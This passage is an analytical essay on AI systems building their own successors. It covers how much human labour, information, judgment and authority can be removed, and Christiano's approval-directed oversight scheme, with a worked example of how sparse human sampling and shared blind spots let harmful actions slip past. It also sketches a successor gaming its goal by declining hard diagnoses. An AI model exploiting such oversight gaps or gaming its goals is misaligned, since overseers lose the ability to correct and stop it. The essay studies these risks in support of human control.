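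Amdahl's law offers a rough way to compare the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with the 1.7-fold gain that Lifland and colleagues calculated for the whole company. Exaggeration could explain much of the gap. But if the twelvefold figure were accurate, AI would be speeding up only about 45% of the work that determines the pace of progress. Even if AI did that share instantly, progress would be no more than about 1.8 times its old speed until the company handed over more of the remaining work or bought enough chips to shorten the wait.

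## How far human help can be reduced

A company that is waiting for its people will want to know how much of their help it could do without. The answer depends on the kind of help. Suppose the company wants its next model to give farmers better advice about crop diseases. People might contribute:

- *labour*, such as writing the training code and restarting crashed runs;
- *information about the world*, such as photographs of sick plants and laboratory reports on what was wrong with them;
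- *judgment*, such as deciding that a rare disease that destroys a harvest matters more than a common one that spots the leaves;
- *authority*, meaning permission for the new model to take over the building of the next version.

A system needs people for labour, information and judgment only until it can do the work as well as they can. Authority depends on who ought to decide, not on ability. A good driver still needs the owner's permission to take a car, and a system that could build its successor unaided would still need permission to do so.

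Labour is the easiest kind of human help to imagine eliminating. Anthropic expects people to stop writing code entirely once AI's code is as good as theirs, and to review it instead. Companies have begun to hand reviewing over to AI too. The last jobs to go will probably be physical ones, such as repairing a cooling pump, though robots could in principle do those as well.

People could also supply far less of the information. An agent with cameras in the fields and an account at a testing laboratory could find out what is killing the wheat without anyone telling it. But a chain of systems meant to serve people still needs facts about those people, such as what farmers can afford and which instructions they misread. People remain the source of these facts, even if a system collects them by watching and asking.

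Most of the disagreement is about judgment.

### Whether judgment is one more skill to learn

Pitrat wanted AI to do most of the work of building its own final state. In the same 1995 text, which Porcheron quotes, he expected progress to be slow at first and then speed up, because each advance would help with later ones. Hubert Dreyfus believed that computers had fixed limits, and Pitrat had earlier replied that nobody could show the human mind didn't have the same ones. If people share a limit, it is no reason to keep them in the process. But Pitrat wrote "most", and he didn't explain what people would still do at the end.

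Anthropic argues that AI research needs less inspiration than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is the kind of work Claude does best. On the cautious reading, people still set the directions, a small fraction of the work, and progress still compounds because each person directs much more work. On the bolder reading, models lack research judgment for now but will acquire it, as they acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

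The comparison with jokes is limited because feedback on research choices is slower and less complete. Anyone can tell within seconds if an explanation of a joke works, so a model can get millions of quick corrections. A choice of research direction may take a year to prove right or wrong, and nobody learns what the rejected directions would have produced. Models have improved at suggesting the next step in an investigation, but their suggestions are still usually worse than researchers' good choices. Anthropic itself acknowledges that more data and computing power may not give models the judgment of a great researcher.

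Progress can also depend on new ideas even when they are rare. Suppose each new design leaves room for five years of routine improvement, and efficiency triples each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate. A chain that could only do routine work would become 243 times as efficient, then stop improving until someone had the next idea. If a design left room for 50 years of improvement, the same chain would hardly need new ideas. Nobody knows how much room current designs leave, and Anthropic's argument depends on it.

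### Clark's 60%

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 455*). He expects a demonstration with a weaker, cheaper model within a year or two. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes a plainer version of the prediction, in which a person tells the system "Make a better version of yourself" and it does so on its own.

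Even in that version, a person gives the instruction, which amounts to permission and a very vague goal. The system would do the work and make nearly all of the judgments, including what "better" means. Clark is also forecasting what a model will be able to do, and a company that had such a model could decide not to use it this way.

Clark based his case on public results on parts of the job. In one benchmark, agents fine-tuned small open models to do better on a set of tests. The best agents in April scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions tuned by the models' own developers. Clark considers the agents' result impressive because the human versions came from very good teams. He thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but is less sure about research.

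Clark's main doubt is about AI's creativity. When mathematicians used a Gemini model on about 700 open problems left by Paul Erdős, it produced 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. The standard example of machine insight is still AlphaGo's Move 37, which astonished Go professionals ten years ago. Clark considers this a bad sign, though a weak one.

Later results have already weakened that part of the essay. Genewein and colleagues list several from AI systems, including a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It is now hard to argue that models can't have important new ideas. But people had posed the fluid-flow question long before, and a program can check a proof, so the result is much better evidence that AI can find answers than that it can decide which questions are worth answering.

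If no model can do this by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that only human invention can fix. It is useful that he said so in advance, though a missed date could have more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of chips or a leader who refuses to run the experiment. Anthropic's essay and Clark's forecast shouldn't count as two independent opinions, because Clark co-wrote the essay.

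### The bootstrap fallacy

The opposite view, that unlimited self-improvement is a "bootstrap fallacy", is older. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examines whether this is true of every possible machine or only of the ones people had built by then. He asks whether there is a level of learning ability at which a program can keep improving itself without limit, and calls this level *universality*.

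If people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, that AI can presumably build another like it, but neither may be able to build a better one. Making the AI faster may not change that. Hall calculates that ten years of the usual progress in chips would let a human-level AI read a book in a second, but it might still be unable to learn anything that a patient person couldn't.

He argues from animals and from the history of AI that human help can be reduced only so far. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they will never create a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. People, too, grow up and settle into a stable understanding of the world. Past AI programs either learned within an area that somebody had marked out or were general only because somebody had programmed them to be.

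The remaining argument is about *inductive bias*, the assumptions a learner makes about which patterns are likely. Strong assumptions make learning fast but narrow. A program that assumes crop diseases show on the leaves will learn quickly from photographs of leaves but will never discover root rot. Without that assumption, the program would have to consider so many possibilities that it may learn nothing useful.

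Hall answers this by pointing to science. Individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions, but others have different ones, and sometimes a maverick such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift, turns out to be right. The scientific community shows no sign of a limit to what it can learn. If people can build one machine as good as a research scientist, they can build a community of them, so unlimited improvement is possible in principle. Hall infers that such improvement would need many research-level AIs and would therefore start more slowly than some people feared.

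This is a good answer to the claim that unlimited improvement is impossible, because science has kept improving its own methods. It is a weaker guide to what a company's agents will do, because a thousand copies of one model have much the same assumptions. The nine agents in Anthropic's April project converged on a few similar ideas when people didn't give them different starting points. Hall was also wrong about which abilities would arrive first. He expected early human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers".

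### Whether a closed loop runs out of information

A more precise argument for a limit is that a system that learns only from its own output has no source of new facts. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compares it to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until the sound becomes a howl. He argues that agents with the same training tend to drift towards the same tasks, and that to keep improving they need varied input and something that changes the signal they are trying to improve.

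For facts about the world, the argument is plainly right. If nothing in a model's data records that a new fungus attacks wheat, the model can't discover this by reasoning for longer. Models that revise their own work without outside help show a related weakness. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation with nine language models and seven language pairs. Revision improved the translations' fluency and style, but improved their accuracy much less. The models mostly moved the text towards the way they would have written it anyway.

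A system can gain ability without gaining any facts. The rules of chess already determine whether a move is good, but for centuries people have known the rules without knowing the best moves. Porcheron recounts that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, became the strongest player of chess and the Japanese game shogi by starting from the rules and playing against itself. Similarly, a mathematical proof adds nothing that the axioms didn't already imply, but it lets people and machines use a result that they couldn't use before.

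Experiments go further, because they bring in facts from outside. An agent that trains a small model on cleaned data and measures its errors learns something that was not in any model's training data. Genewein and colleagues think a shortage of good data may be a fairly minor obstacle, because models can train on the results of their actions in simulations and in the real world. Simulations are a weaker source of new facts than the real world. A simulated wheat field can contain only the diseases that somebody programmed into it, or that follow from what they programmed.

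The closed-system argument implies that a bootstrapped chain needs a minimum amount of information from the outside world, but people don't have to provide it. AI research is unusually well suited to getting this information without human help, because most of its experiments run on computers that agents can already operate.

Salvaggio also applies the microphone comparison to the two rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. That seems to be a misreading. The agents that wrote those papers had plenty of new information from the open web, paid computing time and critical reviews of their drafts, but they handled it badly, which is a failure of judgment.

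### Work that no program can check

An experiment can establish that a change made training 5% faster, but a person or a system still has to decide whether the speedup was worth having. Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". A clock is a good substitute for judging a program's speed, but nobody has a signal nearly as good for judging the value of a research programme.

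*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. Most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks with easily checked answers, so scores could rise steeply while AI hardly improved at the rest of the work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that research is difficult to score because success often isn't clear at the time. Researchers may have to go back and try something unconventional even when every measurement so far has looked respectable.

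Kapoor and colleagues still take recursive self-improvement seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they plan to repeat their open-ended tests with newer models to see whether the results change. This is sensible because the gap could widen even while both sides improve. Their main evidence on open-ended research also consists of two papers, which is enough to reject the claim that agents can already do all of it, but not enough to predict much about what agents will be able to do in 2028.

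Chen and colleagues divide the setting of research directions into verifying results and choosing what deserves to be evaluated. Choosing is the harder problem, and better checkers help only with verification. The crop company could run a perfect test of leaf diagnosis for years without learning that its farmers lose far more to bad irrigation. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey study systems that improve against a fixed external standard, so the literature contains very little about loops that also revise the standard.

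An AI system might learn to notice the irrigation problem, since it is a fact about farms. Other choices can't be settled by facts alone. Suppose one version of the model would raise harvests by 8% and another by 5% with half the pesticide. A system may predict very accurately which version farmers and their neighbours would prefer, but if the prediction counts as right because it matches what they want, they are still supplying the standard, even if nobody asks them. A system that doesn't have to match what they want is making the choice itself, and the question becomes whether it should have that authority.

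Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to take over whatever someone understands well enough to specify, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to write down. He welcomes this bottleneck and calls it "essential for remaining in control". But a company that loses weeks to it has a strong incentive to turn that work into tasks for AI. If models become good at those too, the bottleneck will last only where somebody insists on keeping it. Narayanan suggests that regulators target the fully closed loop, which he considers more important and more manageable to regulate than computing power.

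### Hugh, Arthur and the slightly smarter agent

A bootstrapping chain can be designed so that a person's approval drives it. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed such a design, and Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes it using a human overseer named Hugh and an AI agent named Arthur. Arthur takes the actions that Hugh would rate most highly. This is difficult because Hugh may be less intelligent than the agent he has to rate.

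The design gives Hugh, the overseer, more time to judge a decision than the agent had to make it. For example, a person who thinks about a move for an hour can judge a slightly better player who made it in a minute. This oversight produces a slightly smarter agent, which can then help judge one that is smarter still. The process is meant to continue until the available technology, rather than Hugh's own ability, limits the agents.

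In practice it would work roughly like this:

1. Arthur proposes an action, such as removing blurred photographs from the crop model's training data.
2. In a small, random share of cases, the system asks Hugh to rate the action. A model learns from his answers and predicts his ratings for all the other cases.
3. While he thinks, Hugh can consult another copy of Arthur. It might tell him that most of the blurred photographs come from one rainy region, in which case he would give the proposal a low rating.
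4. Hugh also oversees that copy, again with help from Arthur, and so on.

At first Arthur is a poor assistant, because he has learned from few ratings. As the ratings accumulate, Hugh and Arthur together become a better judge, so Arthur learns from better judgments. Eventually Hugh only has to provide a sample of ratings, though his preferences still guide the whole process.

One place the chain could break is where Hugh can't check the work in pieces. Extra time helps him most when he can, as with a long proof that he can follow line by line. If Arthur recommends a direction because it "looks promising", there may be no pieces to check, and Hugh won't be able to tell whether the recommendation is insight or a bad guess, even after a week of thought.

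The sample may also be too small. Suppose Arthur takes 100,000 actions a day and Hugh rates one in 1,000. At ten minutes each, those 100 ratings take nearly 17 hours, a day's work for about two people. If 20 of the day's actions are harmful, Hugh has about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. The model of his ratings has to catch the ones he misses, and it will be least reliable for actions unlike any he has rated.

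Hugh relies on one copy of Arthur to advise him when he judges another, and the two probably share blind spots. Early on, Hugh can check the advice himself, but by the twentieth round he may be able to check it only by asking a third copy. Small errors in his ratings can also add up from round to round.

Hugh could protect himself by taking some of his advice from an older version of Arthur or another company's model, and by having colleagues plant bad proposals to see if he catches them. These measures don't guarantee that the gap between him and Arthur stays small enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond their control if it is vastly beyond their understanding. It says these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve.

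This reverses Christiano's hope, since the overseer's ability would again set the limit. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. Perplexity is convenient because companies already track it, but it doesn't measure whether Hugh can follow what Arthur is doing. OpenAI's proposed condition for passing the first threshold, that people can still monitor the model, is a much closer test of that.

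### Doing the research together

In December 2025, Weston and Foerster, who worked at Meta, proposed "co-improvement", in which people do more than rate actions. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and study errors together, and each would make the other better at research. Weston and Foerster argue that companies should train models for this directly. Models became good at coding because developers built tests and training data for it, and the same effort could go into making them good research partners.

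Foerster had also co-written the original paper on the AI Scientist, which produces whole papers by itself. The new proposal is a deliberate departure from that approach, meant to produce better research instead of more papers.

Weston and Foerster expect research to go faster when people and AI do it together, because they currently excel at different things. Another reason they give is that past leaps needed new data and new methods together, such as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet network that learned from it. Researchers went down many dead ends before they found such combinations. Weston and Foerster also expect joint research to be safer, because people can steer at every stage.

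The safety claim is plausible as long as the people understand what they are steering. The claim about speed has no experiment behind it, and it will stop being true once people add nothing to the quality of the research, because including them can then only slow it down. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. They also accept that success would produce a superintelligent system able to improve itself, yet they want people to remain a necessary part of every kind of decision. Both can be true only if people are necessary by then because they have authority, rather than because the research needs them.

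A company that removes people from its development loop may finish each cycle sooner than its rivals, but it can lose that advantage through mistakes that people would have caught. Suppose two companies double their models' ability with every cycle. One works with people and takes 12 months per cycle, while the other has removed them and takes nine. After three years, the first company's models are 8 times as good as at the start and the second's are 16 times as good. But if the automated company wastes one of its four cycles on a mistake that a person would have noticed, the two are level. On these numbers, keeping people in the loop is at least as fast as removing them if they prevent at least one wasted cycle in four.

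Co-improvement, in which people stay involved in the research, may well be faster now, given how often agents abandon good ideas too early. That advantage will shrink as the agents improve, and the company will then have to chobetween keeping people involved and keeping up with its rivals. Anthropic raises the same difficulty about slowing down alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards, and says this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Once co-improvement is no longer faster, it can last only if a shared rule makes rivals keep people involved too.

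### The smallest job a leader can have

Even if an AI system can eventually supply all the labour, information and judgment needed to build its successor, someone can still permit or forbid the next step, unless people have given that power away or lost it. People disagree about who should hold that power. A company's leader has it today mainly because the company controls the chips, while OpenAI writes that how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence is a question "that society must answer".

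The human leader could do very little and still lead, as long as they set the goal, understand enough to refuse what the AI proposes, and can stop the process.

Setting the goal means stating, before the work begins, what the successor should do better, what it must not lose and what result would count as failure. "Make a better version of yourself" is too vague, because almost any successor would satisfy it. The crop company might ask for more correct diagnoses with no increase in pesticide use. If the successor then raises its accuracy by declining to diagnose difficult plants, the leader has to notice that the goal was badly written and change it. Goal-setting becomes a formality when the system drafts the goals and the leader only picks from its list, or when nobody revises them.

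To refuse, a leader needs to know which findings would justify refusal and have a way to learn of them that doesn't depend on the successor or its builder. Comprehension audits would help show whether anyone on the team understands enough to recognize such findings. OpenAI has warned, in a statement quoted by Narayanan, that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Refusal is a formality when all the evidence comes from the system, or when a leader must prove that something is wrong to refuse but needs no proof to approve.

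To be able to stop the chain, the leader needs control of the computers and a working older version to go back to. The decision also has to be quick. If each cycle lasts a week and the board that can halt the chain meets once a month, the system may be four versions further on before anyone votes. The leader also needs to avoid depending too heavily on the newest version. A company that relies on it for customers, income and network security may have the right to switch it off but be unable to bear the losses.

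Axios reports that the institute Clark heads at Anthropic wants to work out how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, a tabletop exercise that would test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments. The exercise could show whether they can agree in time. But to learn whether stopping works, the company would have to halt a real training run without warning, go back to the older version for a few days and see what breaks.

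A leader can also give permission in advance, for example by letting a system replace itself up to three times as long as each successor passes hidden tests and uses no more computing power than the system before it. A person has still made the decision and can withdraw the permission. But nobody has seen these successors yet, so the decision is only as good as the tests and the limit on replacements. If the leader renews the permission every month without looking at what the last three successors did, the system is in practice deciding for itself.
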